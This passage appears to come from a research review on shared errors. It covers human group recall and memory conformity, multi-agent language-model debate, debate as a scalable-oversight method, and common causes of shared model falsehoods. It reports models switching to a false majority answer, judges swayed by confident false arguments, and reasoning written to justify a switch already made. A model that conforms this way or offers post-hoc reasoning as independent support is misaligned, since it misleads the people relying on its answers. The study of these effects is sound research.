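Groups of people can also stop errors from spreading. Harris, Barnier and Sutton (2012) tested this in *Consensus collaboration enhances group and individual recall accuracy*. They had 135 students study 45 words and recall them alone. One third then recalled the list in groups of three, taking turns to name a word without discussion. Another third also worked in threes, but could write down a word only if all three remembered seeing it. The rest worked alone and formed nominal groups. Finally, everyone recalled the list alone once more.

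| | Nominal groups | Turn-taking | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the list that the group recalled | 75.4% | 65.6% | 58.7% |
| Share of the group's answers that were wrong | 5.5% | 5.8% | 1.5% |
| Share of the list that each person recalled afterwards | 39.1% | 45.6% | 47.4% |
| Share of each person's later answers that were wrong | 7.1% | 6.9% | 3.7% |
| Share of the list in their later answers, pooled | 75.4% | 72.4% | 71.7% |

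The consensus groups made far fewer errors but recalled the fewest words. On average, they recalled about 1.6 fewer wrong words and 7.5 fewer correct words than the nominal groups. That trade-off might suit a witness statement but not a search for possible causes of a fault.

Harris and colleagues used recordings of the discussions to check whether people in consensus groups had kept their doubtful words to themselves. When every word anyone mentioned was counted, these groups had an error rate of 4.2%, which was not clearly different from the other groups' rates. Most of the improvement came from rejecting words after someone suggested them. The averages imply that the groups rejected about two thirds of the wrong words that came up, but only about 9% of the correct ones.

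A vote without discussion could also have removed many errors, but it would have lost more correct words than the consensus groups did. On the final test, the correct words on the three lists from a typical nominal group added up to 117% of the study list counting repeats, but only 75% without repeats. So at most 42% of the study list appeared on two or more lists, and a majority vote could have kept no more than that. The consensus groups kept 59%, probably because people can recognise many words that they failed to recall by themselves.

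People who had worked in consensus groups later recalled more correct words alone than people who had never collaborated, and gave about half as many wrong answers. But their lists also overlapped more, so their pooled recall was lower. Bertalanič and Fortuna's formula describes the same trade-off in groups of language models.

These results come from only 15 groups per condition, and the consensus groups were given instructions that stressed accuracy, as well as being allowed to discuss. But other studies support the main finding. *How collaboration reduces memory errors* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) combined 64 samples from 38 studies, with 6,225 people. Collaborating groups made fewer errors than nominal groups (g = 0.74) but also recalled less (g = 0.71). The researchers call the reduction in errors "error pruning."

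| Way of working together | Reduction in errors (g) | Reduction in recall (g) |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| Free discussion | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Taking turns | 0.07 | 0.82 |

Taking turns did not clearly reduce errors, presumably because people had no chance to object. The differences in recall between the three methods could be due to chance, so Sun and colleagues found no sign that requiring consensus lowers recall more than the other methods do. Only eight samples used turn-taking, and some of the reduction in errors may come from groups saying less overall. Harris and colleagues avoided the second problem by measuring errors as a share of each group's answers.

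### Why the two sets of results differ

Harris and colleagues argue that memory conformity experiments make it nearly impossible for groups to catch errors. If two people have seen different videos, neither can correct the other, and they can agree only if one of them reports something they did not see. A confederate who introduces errors on purpose has no interest in correcting them. When everyone has seen the same event and is trying to get it right, giving way to a partner may often make a person's account more accurate. Wright, Self and Justice also found, for example, that people recognised cars better after a partner gave them correct information.

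This argument explains some of the difference, but errors also spread among real witnesses who saw a single event. After the murder of the Swedish foreign minister Anna Lindh in 2003, witnesses waited together in a small room, where one mentioned a camouflage jacket. Several then described the jacket to the police, who included it in a national alert. Surveillance footage showed the killer had worn a grey hooded top. The witnesses were free to talk, but nobody had asked them to keep only the details each of them remembered seeing.

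### How far the comparison with models holds

Collaborative inhibition causes groups to leave items out, while memory conformity causes them to add false ones, so the two suggest different precautions. Inhibition would matter when several models search for bugs, sources or possible explanations. If models behave like people, they will find more as nominal groups, working separately and pooling their results, than by building one list together. Song's pairs of reviewers were nominal groups. A test for inhibition would compare them with reviewers who read each other's findings as they worked. Models may not show the effect, since nobody has established that they have a retrieval order that a partner can disrupt in the way Basden and colleagues describe.

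The results on conformity suggest that a model will sometimes replace a correct answer with another model's confident mistake, especially if several models repeat it. Gong and colleagues' experiment with drafts showed that a single message can be enough to cause this, and experiments on debating models test the effect of a majority. But models have no reputation to protect, so social pressure can't affect them exactly as it affects people, even if training has made them agreeable.

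Models have no close counterpart to lasting changes in human memory either. Reading a message does not alter a model's parameters, so a new session without the message is free of its influence. An error in the message persists only if someone stores it where a model will read it again, such as in training text or in the skill files that spread the invented package react-codeshift.

One way to apply error pruning to models is to have them reject any claim that they can't all support. This worked in Harris and colleagues' experiment because when one person falsely remembered a word, the other two usually had no memory of it. It should work for models when only one of them has invented a claim. But a person can notice that they don't remember a word, whereas a model may accept a claim it has never encountered because it sounds plausible.

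People and models differ most in what they know before they communicate. Witnesses see an event for themselves, so their agreement is good evidence until they talk, and the police can preserve its value by keeping them apart. Keeping language models apart doesn't make their agreement as valuable, because they have already learned from much of the same text, including its falsehoods. The students in the recall experiments had also studied the same material, but that material defined the correct answers.

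Some memory experiments come close to this situation because they use lists that lead many people to the same error. A list might contain "bed", "rest" and "dream" but not "sleep", which many people then remember seeing. Harris and colleagues summarise several studies that gave such lists to groups, and the results conflict. Basden and colleagues found that groups recalled the missing words about as often as nominal groups in one experiment and more often in another. Maki and colleagues found that groups recalled them less often, and Takahashi found the same in two of three experiments.

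Even the favourable results don't show that a group can correct an error all its members share. Suppose each of three people falsely recalls "sleep" 40% of the time, independently of the others. A nominal group will include the word 78% of the time, because one person's mistake is enough. A group that discusses its answers and includes the word 60% of the time would appear to be pruning errors, although it would be wrong more often than one person working alone. A better test would record what each person recalls before the discussion, then count how often the group rejects a false word that all three had written down.

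## Debate between models

In Harris and colleagues' experiment, discussion helped students reject words that only one of them had misremembered. Discussion also spread mistakes among eyewitnesses. Developers who let language models debate hope the models will correct each other's mistakes, but debate may spread those mistakes instead. In most experiments so far, the models quickly agreed but were about as accurate as a simple vote would have been.

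### Two kinds of debate

Researchers use "debate" for two designs. In the older one, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018) as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They hoped that lies would be harder to defend than to expose, so that a judge could reach the right verdict on a question too hard to answer alone.

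In the newer design, several models, often copies of the same one, answer a question separately, with no assigned sides. Each then reads the others' answers and reasoning and answers again. After a few rounds, a majority vote decides the final answer. Du and colleagues introduced the standard version in 2023, and most of the experiments below follow it.

If every model starts with the same wrong answer, a debate that aims for consensus does not prompt any model to object, while a debate with assigned sides requires at least one to argue against the answer.

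### How repetition can outweigh a correct answer

Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, offer a theory of how a debate for consensus can go wrong. They treat each debater as inferring which idea, or "concept", lies behind the question. A debater's training and the question itself give each concept a starting weight. The debater then multiplies that weight by the probability that the concept would have produced each message it reads. After n messages, the weight of concept θ is proportional to

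P(θ) · P(question | θ) · P(message 1 | θ) · … · P(message n | θ).

Suppose a debater favours the right concept over a wrong one by 3 to 1, and each message that gives the wrong answer is twice as likely under the wrong concept. The first such message lowers the odds to 3 to 2. The second lowers them to 3 to 4, so the debater now favours the wrong concept. Enough repeated wrong answers can therefore influence the debater more than the question itself does.

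When messages come from models that learned the same falsehood from the same text, a debater who switches answers because of them is counting one mistake several times. Switching would be reasonable if each message were separate evidence. Estornell and Liu prove that the debaters' expected accuracy falls as more of them share a misconception. They doubt that adding models would help, since models with similar training data will probably share the misconception too. In their theory, a good argument can still change a debater's answer. A message that is eight times as likely under the right concept as under the wrong one would turn odds of 3 to 4 for the right concept into 6 to 1.

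### Why debate may leave accuracy unchanged

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) uses a simpler model, in which a debater's belief is a set of counts, one for each possible answer. A debater with a count of three for the right answer and two for a wrong one answers correctly with probability 3/5. After each round, the debater adds one to the matching count for every answer it has seen, including its own.

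If three copies all start with these counts, the number that answer correctly in the first round determines the beliefs of all three in the second.

| Right answers in round one | Probability | New counts (right, wrong) | Chance that a copy is right in round two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 3, 5 | 37.5% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 4, 4 | 50% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 5, 3 | 62.5% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 6, 2 | 75% |

The average of the figures in the last column, weighted by their probabilities, is 60%, exactly where the copies started. Mathematicians call a quantity a martingale if its expected next value always equals its current value. Some debates move towards the truth and others away from it, and on average these cancel out.

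The theorem applies only to each debater's chance of being right, so a majority vote can still become less accurate. In this example, the majority is right 64.8% of the time in the first round and 64.2% in the second, because by then all three copies have read the same answers and are more likely to err together.

The proof assumes that the debaters whose answers a model reads are, on average, as likely to be right as the model itself, which is true of copies. It also assumes that every answer adds one count, however good the reasoning behind it. Anyone who expects debate to work would dispute this second assumption, because sound reasoning should persuade more than faulty reasoning. The theorem therefore leaves open the possibility that debate among copies can raise their accuracy, but only if right answers are more persuasive than wrong ones.

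In Choi and colleagues' experiments, debate was mostly no more accurate than a simple vote. Averaged over seven tests, a vote among five copies of Llama-3.1-8B was right 72.4% of the time, compared with 69.3% after two rounds of debate and 67.6% after five. For Qwen2.5-7B, the vote scored 76.9% and two rounds of debate 73.8%, but this gap comes entirely from a test of simple arithmetic, and both averaged about 73% on the other six tests. On the arithmetic test, the vote scored 99%, a single copy 81%, and debate between 67% and 76%. A fall that large is hard to explain if debate is a martingale, meaning that it leaves a model's expected belief in the correct answer unchanged.

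Choi and colleagues also tried to make debates favour correct answers. When they locked in every correct answer as soon as it appeared, Qwen's accuracy rose above 82%, but this method requires knowing the answers in advance. Steering the debaters towards the majority answer avoids that requirement, but it raised accuracy to 76% at best, slightly below a plain vote without debate.

### Debate compared with solitary reflection

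A model in a debate may revise its answer because it sees other answers or because it tries the question again. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) separated these effects in *Who Convinced Whom?* They had three copies of a small model answer a question and then debate it for three rounds. In a matched "reflection" condition, each copy went through the same rounds but saw only its own earlier answer. They used 2,400 questions about knowledge, moral judgement and safety, of which 1,700 had a reference answer, and repeated the experiment with three different models.

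| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, debate minus first-round vote | +1.2 points | +0.5 points | +1.2 points |
| Unanimous wrong answers, debate minus reflection | +3.1 points | +7.4 points | +3.6 points |
| Answer changes settled before the copy wrote any reasoning, debate | 65.4% | 52.4% | 48.5% |
| The same, reflection | 22.3% | 35.4% | 12.6% |

Debate improved on the first-round vote by about one point for Qwen and Gemma and by less for Llama, whose gain could be due to chance. Debate clearly beat reflection only for Llama, because Llama became less accurate when it reflected alone. The more consistent effect was that all three copies of a model agreed on a wrong answer more often after a debate.

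Debate can increase the number of wrong answers that models agree on without making them less accurate. Suppose three copies of a model answer 100 yes-or-no questions. They agree on 70 and are right on 60 of those. On the other 30 they split two to one, and the majority is right on 15, so a majority vote is right on 75 questions overall. If debate turns every majority into a consensus, the group is still right on 75, but all 100 answers are now unanimous. The share of unanimous answers that are wrong rises from 14% to 25%, and unanimity no longer helps identify which answers are more likely to be right.

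Similarly, when a two-to-one split became unanimous in Batra and colleagues' debates, the group settled on the original majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases. In longer debates of twelve rounds, 94% to 99% of the groups that had disagreed at first ended up unanimous, compared with about 36% when the copies reflected alone. On these questions, the three debaters ended up worth only 1.02 to 1.07 effective votes, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for the copies that reflected alone. The formula for effective votes puts the correlation at 0.90 or more after debate and 0.38 or less after reflection. When nearly every group is unanimous, the number of effective votes is almost bound to be close to one, because copies that give the same answer are right or wrong together.

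The researchers also tested when the debaters changed their minds. They interrupted a copy just after it had read the others' messages and made it answer at once. In about half to two thirds of the cases where a debater changed its answer, it already gave the new answer when interrupted. Much of the reasoning it would have written next therefore justified a switch it had already made, so readers of the transcript shouldn't treat that reasoning as independent support.

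Debaters responded to arguments as well as to bare answers. For Qwen, reading only the reasoning of a copy that disagreed multiplied the odds of that copy's answer, relative to the reader's own, by about 3.7, compared with 1.8 for reading only the answer. This suggests that debaters don't simply count answers, but it doesn't show that sound arguments persuade them more than unsound ones. Labelling another copy's message as the reader's own earlier opinion, without changing its wording, also raised the odds of its answer, by a factor of 2.1 to 3.7.

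Each of these debates was between copies of the same model, with roughly 8 to 10 billion parameters. The copies have the same knowledge and their answers differ only by chance, so debate gives each copy little new information. Larger models, or different ones, might gain more from debate.

### Debates between different models

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) tested ten mixed groups of three, drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and compared each group's vote before and after two rounds of debate. Accuracy fell in 21 of the 30 comparisons, including all ten on common-sense questions. Four of the groups are shown here.

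| Group | Common sense | MMLU | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6% → 74.8% | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Mistral | 74.6% → 72.4% | 82.8% → 80.8% | 93.4% → 93.0% |
| One of each | 66.6% → 65.4% | 57.8% → 63.4% | 86.8% → 90.2% |
| One Llama, two Mistral | 53.4% → 46.8% | 40.0% → 28.0% | 61.0% → 64.8% |

Many of the changes are small enough to be due to chance. The large losses occurred in groups where weaker models were in the majority. Persuasion may not explain some of these losses, since a score of 28% is close to what guessing would achieve on four-option questions, and a weak model may have stopped giving readable answers. The group with one of each model gained 5.6 points on MMLU, but GPT-4o-mini alone scored 82.6%, so a user would have done far better without the other two.

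Models were most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other model in the group shared it. Wynn and colleagues told the models they would receive a payoff for each correct answer, but this didn't make them abandon correct answers less often, and in many cases they did so more often.

In *M3MAD-Bench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that mixing models did less harm. On three text-only tests, mixed groups averaged 72.9% after a debate, the same as the best group of identical models and well above the worst (63.6%). Mixing could therefore make sense for someone who doesn't know which model is best. *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), which evaluates five debate methods on nine benchmarks, also recommends using different models.

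*M3MAD-Bench* also includes a manual review of 100 failed debates. In 65 of them, the debaters reinforced each other's wrong assumptions. In 17, a debater gave the right answer but the final step missed it. In the rest, either a debater gave up a right answer to join a wrong consensus, or the discussion deteriorated into repetition or badly formatted answers. Debate may not have caused all of the 65 failures in the first group, because models that already share a wrong answer would also fail if they only voted.

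### Facing a false majority

An experimenter can measure how readily a model gives way to other debaters by scripting what they say, much as memory researchers use confederates. Xu, An and colleagues (2026) did this with 13 models and 4,838 multiple-choice questions in *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*. They named their benchmark after the Mandela effect, in which many people share the same false memory.

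Each model first answered alone, then answered again after reading messages from peers who all supported the same plausible wrong answer. In one version the peers had no particular roles. In the other, one peer introduced the error, one added invented details, one stressed how many agreed, one posed as an expert, and one expressed doubts before giving in. The table shows how often models switched to a wrong answer on questions they had answered correctly alone.

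| Model | Error rate alone | Switched, peers without roles | Switched, peers with roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 17.6% | 27.4% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 20.5% | 15.5% | 35.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.8% | 40.3% | 49.1% |
| GPT-4o | 26.0% | 46.0% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30.2% | 60.6% | 47.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.5% | 67.0% | 68.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.6% | 61.7% | 99.5% |

Xu and colleagues also tested whether the errors persisted when a model later saw only a summary of the conversation. Some of those results contradict each other. For example, GPT-5's error rate supposedly rose to 39%, although it changed its answer on fewer than 2% of the questions it had got right.

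Qwen3-235B and GPT-4o had similar error rates when answering alone, but Qwen gave in to its peers more often, so knowledge alone doesn't protect a model. For GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, the switching rate rose with the number of false peers, from about 37% with one to about 56% with seven. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) predicts a more abrupt change, in which a group develops a shared bias once its members' tendency to conform passes a threshold.

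These rates measure how easily models can be swayed, not how often debates mislead them. When several real peers agree on a falsehood, the model reading their messages will often have already made the same mistake.

Prompts can make a model less likely to change its answer in a debate. When Xu and colleagues told GPT-4o to settle on its own answer first and to demand good reasons for changing it, its switching rate with role-playing peers fell from 56% to 17%. Training a model to resist its peers can also make it reject correct answers. After Llama-3.1-8B had trained only on examples of resisting mistaken peers, it gave wrong answers to 38.5% of the questions it had answered correctly alone when its peers gave the right answer. It had apparently learned to contradict them. Adding examples of helpful peers to the training reduced this figure to 1.1%, and the model still resisted most of the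 mistaken peers.

Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, set up a less artificial conflict. They tested three open models, the largest with about 120 billion parameters. They gave a misleading passage to one, two or all three copies of a model and then let the copies debate. They compared the result with a vote among three copies that answered separately, where the same number had read the passage. With one misled copy, debate was never clearly better than the vote. On moral questions, it was 7 to 12 points worse, because the misled copy sometimes persuaded the others instead of being outvoted.

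When most or all of the copies had read the passage, debate beat the vote by up to 24 points, although one of the three models improved on only some of the tasks. If all three copies are misled, none of them has better information, so at least part of this gain must have another source. It may come from having several chances to reconsider, since each voter answered only once. A reflection condition like Batra and colleagues' would test this. Adding a sentence to the prompt warning that the passage might be unreliable also helped, raising accuracy by up to 18 points in debates that ended with a vote.

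In both experiments, the models could usually produce the correct answer on their own, so they had an alternative to the false claim they were given, but a model that learned the falsehood in training lacks that alternative.

### Diverse starting answers and confidence

Choi and colleagues' theorem suggests giving right answers more influence. Another option is to make it more likely that at least one copy starts with a right answer. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried both in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, using groups of five copies. To diversify the starting answers, they sampled ten and kept five that included as many different answers as possible. To give right answers more influence, they trained the model to attach a confidence score from 0 to 10 to each answer and to take other copies' scores into account. The table shows average accuracy on six tests.

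| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Vote without debate | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Debate from diverse answers | 74.9% | 69.5% |
| Debate with trained confidence scores | 75.5% | 70.9% |
| Both | 76.0% | 70.8% |

Each change made debate slightly better than a vote instead of worse. The comparison favors debate, because the diverse groups drew on ten sampled answers and the voters on five, and because the confidence training used correct answers from four of the six tests. But debate with the trained scores also beat the vote on the other two tests, by 1.5 to 6.2 points.

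With diverse groups, the share of questions with at least one right starting answer rose from 79% to 91% for Qwen and from 74% to 90% for Llama. Yet final accuracy was only about one point above the vote's, so the debaters must have rejected many of the right answers they were given.

Confidence scores help only if they are higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and Zhu and colleagues assume in their proof that they are. This assumption may not hold for a falsehood that is common in the training text. If the falsehood appears there as often as a fact does, models may state it just as confidently.

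Past results may be a better guide than a model's own confidence. In *Remember and Reweight*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave debaters a record of earlier debates, with the answers marked right or wrong. Debaters could look up similar cases and see whether the positions others were now taking had tended to be right. The researchers tested this with Qwen2.5-7B on questions that most copies of the model had initially got wrong. Ordinary debate ended with the right answer on about 17.5% of the economics and engineering questions. With the record, this rose to 29% in economics and 27% in engineering. The method doesn't need the answer to the current question, but someone has to mark the earlier answers.

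Other methods filter the messages. *Hear Both Sides* (2026) describes a system that passes on only answers that disagree, and reports gains that tend to grow with the number of debaters. Estornell and Liu prove that, in their theoretical model, dropping similar messages makes a group less likely to settle on a misconception that at least half of its members share. Neither method can help if all the models give the same wrong answer, because there is no disagreement to preserve.

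### Debaters with assigned sides

Two studies from 2024 are the best-known tests of Irving and colleagues' proposal with language models. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues had two models argue for different answers to a question about a long story. The debaters could read the story, but the judges could not. Model judges were right 76% of the time with a debate and 48% without one. For human judges, the figures were 88% and 60%.

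*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, tested weaker models as judges of stronger ones on a wider range of tasks. Judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser who had to argue for a randomly assigned answer. Debate also worked better than letting the judge answer directly when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, but the results of that comparison were mixed on other tasks.

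Later experiments without such a hidden text have been discouraging. *M3MAD-Bench* includes a design in which one debater must play devil's advocate against the other. The table compares this design's average accuracy on seven text-only tests with that of three alternatives.

| Model | Single answer | Vote of five answers | Debate for consensus | Forced disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.0% | 52.6% | 53.9% | 38.2% |
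| InternLM3-8B | 60.3% | 61.5% | 61.3% | 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% | 45.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 65.3% | 66.0% | 67.0% | 63.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.2% | 68.2% | 68.7% | 60.1% |

Forced disagreement was less accurate than a single answer with every model. Some of the loss may come from trouble with the format, since Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on one mathematics test fell from 75% to 41%, while the 14-billion-parameter version lost nothing on the same test. But GPT-4o-mini still lost six points overall.

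A confident delivery can also mislead a model acting as judge. Wynn and colleagues describe an experiment by Agarwal and Khanna (2025) in which one debater calmly gave a true answer and another gave a false one with confidence and emotion. The judge often chose the false answer, with high confidence.

None of these experiments singled out questions on which the debaters and the judge all start with the same false belief. Assigning the debaters opposite sides ensures that one of them argues against that belief, but whether this helps depends on the evidence available. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, a debater could quote a line from the story that contradicted the other side. In programming, a debater could offer a test case. For example, many coding agents made the same mistake about the smallest circle around three points, and a single test with a long, flat triangle would expose it.

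The judge has no such test for an obscure fact. A debater that never learned the truth can only make a plausible case for it, and its opponent can make an equally plausible case for the falsehood. If the judge initially favours the falsehood by 4 to 1 and finds both cases equally convincing, the odds stay at 4 to 1.

For a debate to reach the right answer, someone has to propose it. In a multiple-choice test, the experimenter includes it among the options. When the question is open-ended and every model gives the same false answer, the debater assigned to oppose that answer can only say it is wrong or make up another one. When the shared answer is true, the opponent has to argue for a false one, which the judge may accept.

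Researchers could test the design on questions to which both debaters and the judge separately give the same wrong answer. One debater would have to defend the right answer, and the researchers would count how often the judge changed its answer. They would then repeat the test on questions that all three get right, with one debater defending a wrong answer. If the judge changed its answer about equally often in both cases, the debates would not help distinguish shared falsehoods from shared knowledge.

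## Where shared errors come from and which checks escape them

Votes, reviews and debates among models rarely expose a falsehood that all of them have learned. The checks that can expose it depend on how the models came to share it. Two models state the same falsehood only if both miss the right answer and something leads them to the same wrong one. Some causes, such as the difficulty of a question, explain why both models are wrong but not why they give the same wrong answer.

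### What overlapping text leaves out and repeats

Developers get much of their training text from the same places. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) note in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* that GPT, Llama, PaLM, Jamba and Phi models all learned from parts of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Teams that filter this archive separately often keep the same pages. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) reports that two collections by independent teams share 9.19 billion tokens (word fragments) of Turkish text. The overlap varies a lot. Of three Arabic collections, one pair shares 9.16 billion tokens and another only 0.41 billion.

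Models that learn from the same text also miss whatever it leaves out. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, analyse this risk for simple classifiers, and their arithmetic also applies to facts. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a fact. A random collection of 1,000 documents omits it with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. If three developers share that collection, all three models lack the fact 37% of the time. If each developer gathers a separate collection, all three lack it only 5% of the time. Retraining on the same collection can remove errors caused by chance during training, but it can't supply a missing fact.

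A gap in a model's knowledge doesn't determine which wrong answer it gives. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, it gave three different wrong dates. Two models that guess dates at random would agree, on average, about once in 365 questions.

A falsehood that appears many times in the training text supplies a particular wrong answer. To test which errors survive training, Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on 5,000 maths problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only reproduced these frequencies would give the correct solutions 50% of the probability. The largest of the four main models, with 86 million parameters, gave them 59% when the wrong solutions contained random mistakes and 49% when the wrong solutions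 followed consistent false rules. The three smaller models didn't favour the correct solutions in either case.

Common misconceptions resemble a consistent false rule more than random mistakes, so they may survive training in many models. But consistency isn't always enough for an error to survive. In another of Krestnikov's experiments, the correct solutions scored 56% against a single false multiplication rule. Krestnikov also didn't test whether separately trained models made the same errors.

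### Experiments that vary the training data

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, came closest to testing whether shared training data causes shared errors. They trained groups of two or three simple classifiers on records about people, such as 1,000 German credit contracts. The classifiers in a group either all learned from the same records or each learned from a separate sample of the same dataset. They then compared the share of people whom every classifier in a group got wrong with the share expected if the errors were independent.

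Classifiers trained on the same records generally failed on the same people more often than classifiers trained on separate records, although their error rates were almost identical. The difference shrank as the training sets grew. This matters for language models because two very large samples of the same kind of text contain nearly the same patterns, even if they share no documents. Companies that collected entirely different web pages might therefore still build models that share errors.

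Li and colleagues varied how much training data two models shared, from none to all of it. The more data the models shared, the more similar their internal activity became, both in image classifiers and in small language models trained on Shakespeare or children's stories. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained two image classifiers on identical pictures but had them label the pictures by shape, digit or colour. The classifiers were more alike when their labels covered more of the same features, so sharing a task also makes models similar. The researchers didn't measure whether the models made the same mistakes.

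*Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026) describes small language models that differed only in their training text, which in one case was the Encyclopaedia Britannica. The models had different relative strengths on five tests. This offers some hope that training models on different text would make them err differently, but the comparison covered skills, not shared errors.

None of these experiments counted the falsehoods that two language models share. A direct test would plant a falsehood in the training text of both models, one, or neither, and then measure how often they agreed on it.

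### Associations that are usually right

Training text can lead models to a false answer that the text never states. Many people with surnames ending in "-kov" were born in Russia, so a model that knows nothing else about such a person may give a Russian birthplace. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) studied such associations with 20,000 invented people, each with six attributes such as a birth city and an employer. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined an attribute; otherwise, the researchers chose it at random. They trained models on half of the people and kept the rest to test how the models handled people absent from the training data.

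As ρ rose, standard methods became worse at detecting hallucinations. They look for signs of uncertainty in a model's probabilities or internal activity, and a model that follows a strong association shows few. Wang and colleagues also trained models to answer "I don't know" about unfamiliar people. With stronger associations, the models gave that answer less often and recalled fewer facts about the people they did know. Larger models, up to a billion parameters, did no better.

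The researchers then asked GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and two open models real questions, and measured how often the subjects of each question and answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. The closer the association, the more confident the models were and the more consistently they repeated an answer. For the two open models, most detection methods did barely better than chance on the closest associations. This part of the evidence is only correlational, because nobody varied the associations in those models' training data.

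Wang and colleagues' results suggest why different models might agree, although they did not compare models' answers. Suppose a surname determines the birth city of 70% of the people who have it, and the rest come from many different cities. Two models that have learned this pattern from separate texts will give the same city for every unfamiliar person with that surname, and both will be wrong about almost 30% of them. Asking either model again will produce the same city. Because the guess is sensible, it is hard for a developer to train away. Wang and colleagues prove, for a simplified kind of learner, that any model that generalises well will rely on such patterns.

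A model may follow an association even when it can correctly state the relevant facts. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, because people usually walk short distances, although the car has to be at the car wash. In a related test, models chose which of two similar scientists matched a description that contained one decisive fact. They were wrong on 2.5% to 37% of the questions, depending on the model and its settings. In many of these cases, the model answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately.

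Models do not all make the same mistakes. On 500 everyday questions like the one about the car wash, DeepSeek made 182 mistakes, Claude 81, GPT 44 and Gemini 18, so all four were wrong together on at most 18 questions. Checking answers with a more accurate model may help catch errors like these, and so may asking one model about each fact separately.

### Why models guess

A model that lacks an answer could decline to give one. Kalai and colleagues explain in two steps why models often guess instead. Their first step concerns pretraining. If a model produced only true statements, its probabilities would also separate true statements from false ones. Producing true statements is therefore at least as hard as recognising them. Kalai and colleagues prove that

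generation error ≥ 2 × recognition error − (valid answers / false answers) − δ.

Recognition error is the share of statements that the model misjudges when half are true and half are random falsehoods. The last term, δ, measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the training text, and pretraining tends to make it small. A birthday question has 364 false answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so the middle term is about 0.5%. If δ is negligible, a model that misjudges 10% of statements about birthdays will give wrong dates at least 19% of the time.

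Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. The share of birthdays that appear exactly once in the training text is a good estimate of the share missing from it. If 20% appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

Kalai and colleagues also examined ten popular tests and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". On such tests, a model that is 30% sure of an answer earns 0.3 points on average by guessing and none by declining, so developers who train for high scores encourage guessing. The researchers propose telling models to answer only if they are more than t confident, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 0.5, a wrong answer loses one point, and the same guess earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points on average.

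Kalai and colleagues support this argument with proofs and their survey of tests, not by training models under different scoring rules. The argument also concerns one model at a time. When several models lack the same fact, rewarding guesses can lead each of them to give a wrong answer, but those answers match only if there are few options or something else favours one option.

### Errors learned from other models

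Developers often train a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher". In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this passes on mistakes. They made teachers end a list of eight items one item early in about 20% of outputs, a mistake that students almost never made. Students that trained on text written by the teacher picked up the mistake at about the same rate.

In a newer method, the student writes its own answers and the teacher grades every token. The effect on the students' error rate depended on the grading formula. One formula raised it by 13 to 23 percentage points, while the one common in recent post-training raised it by less than 0.05 points over 42 training steps. The common formula changes a student's choices in proportion to how often the student already makes them, so it hardly affects very rare ones. This only delays some errors, since three of eight runs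 with one student model picked up the error when training lasted 210 steps. Students that already made the error in 0.11% of their outputs picked it up within 42 steps.

Two students that inherit the same fault don't necessarily make correlated errors. These teachers dropped the last item at random, so two students that each did so on 20% of prompts would both do it on 4%, the rate expected if their errors were independent. A false fact affects particular questions, so two students that inherited it would fail on the same ones. But Li and colleagues didn't test false facts, only faults in lists and database queries. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) reports that students can also inherit a teacher's overconfidence, which would make them guess where they might have declined to answer.

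Related models tend to hallucinate on the same questions. *HalluScore* (2026) reports an overlap of 70% for two Qwen models and 66% for two DeepSeek models. Models in the same family usually also have similar training text and design, so these figures can't show how much of the overlap comes from learning from each other's outputs.

### Similar designs and training methods

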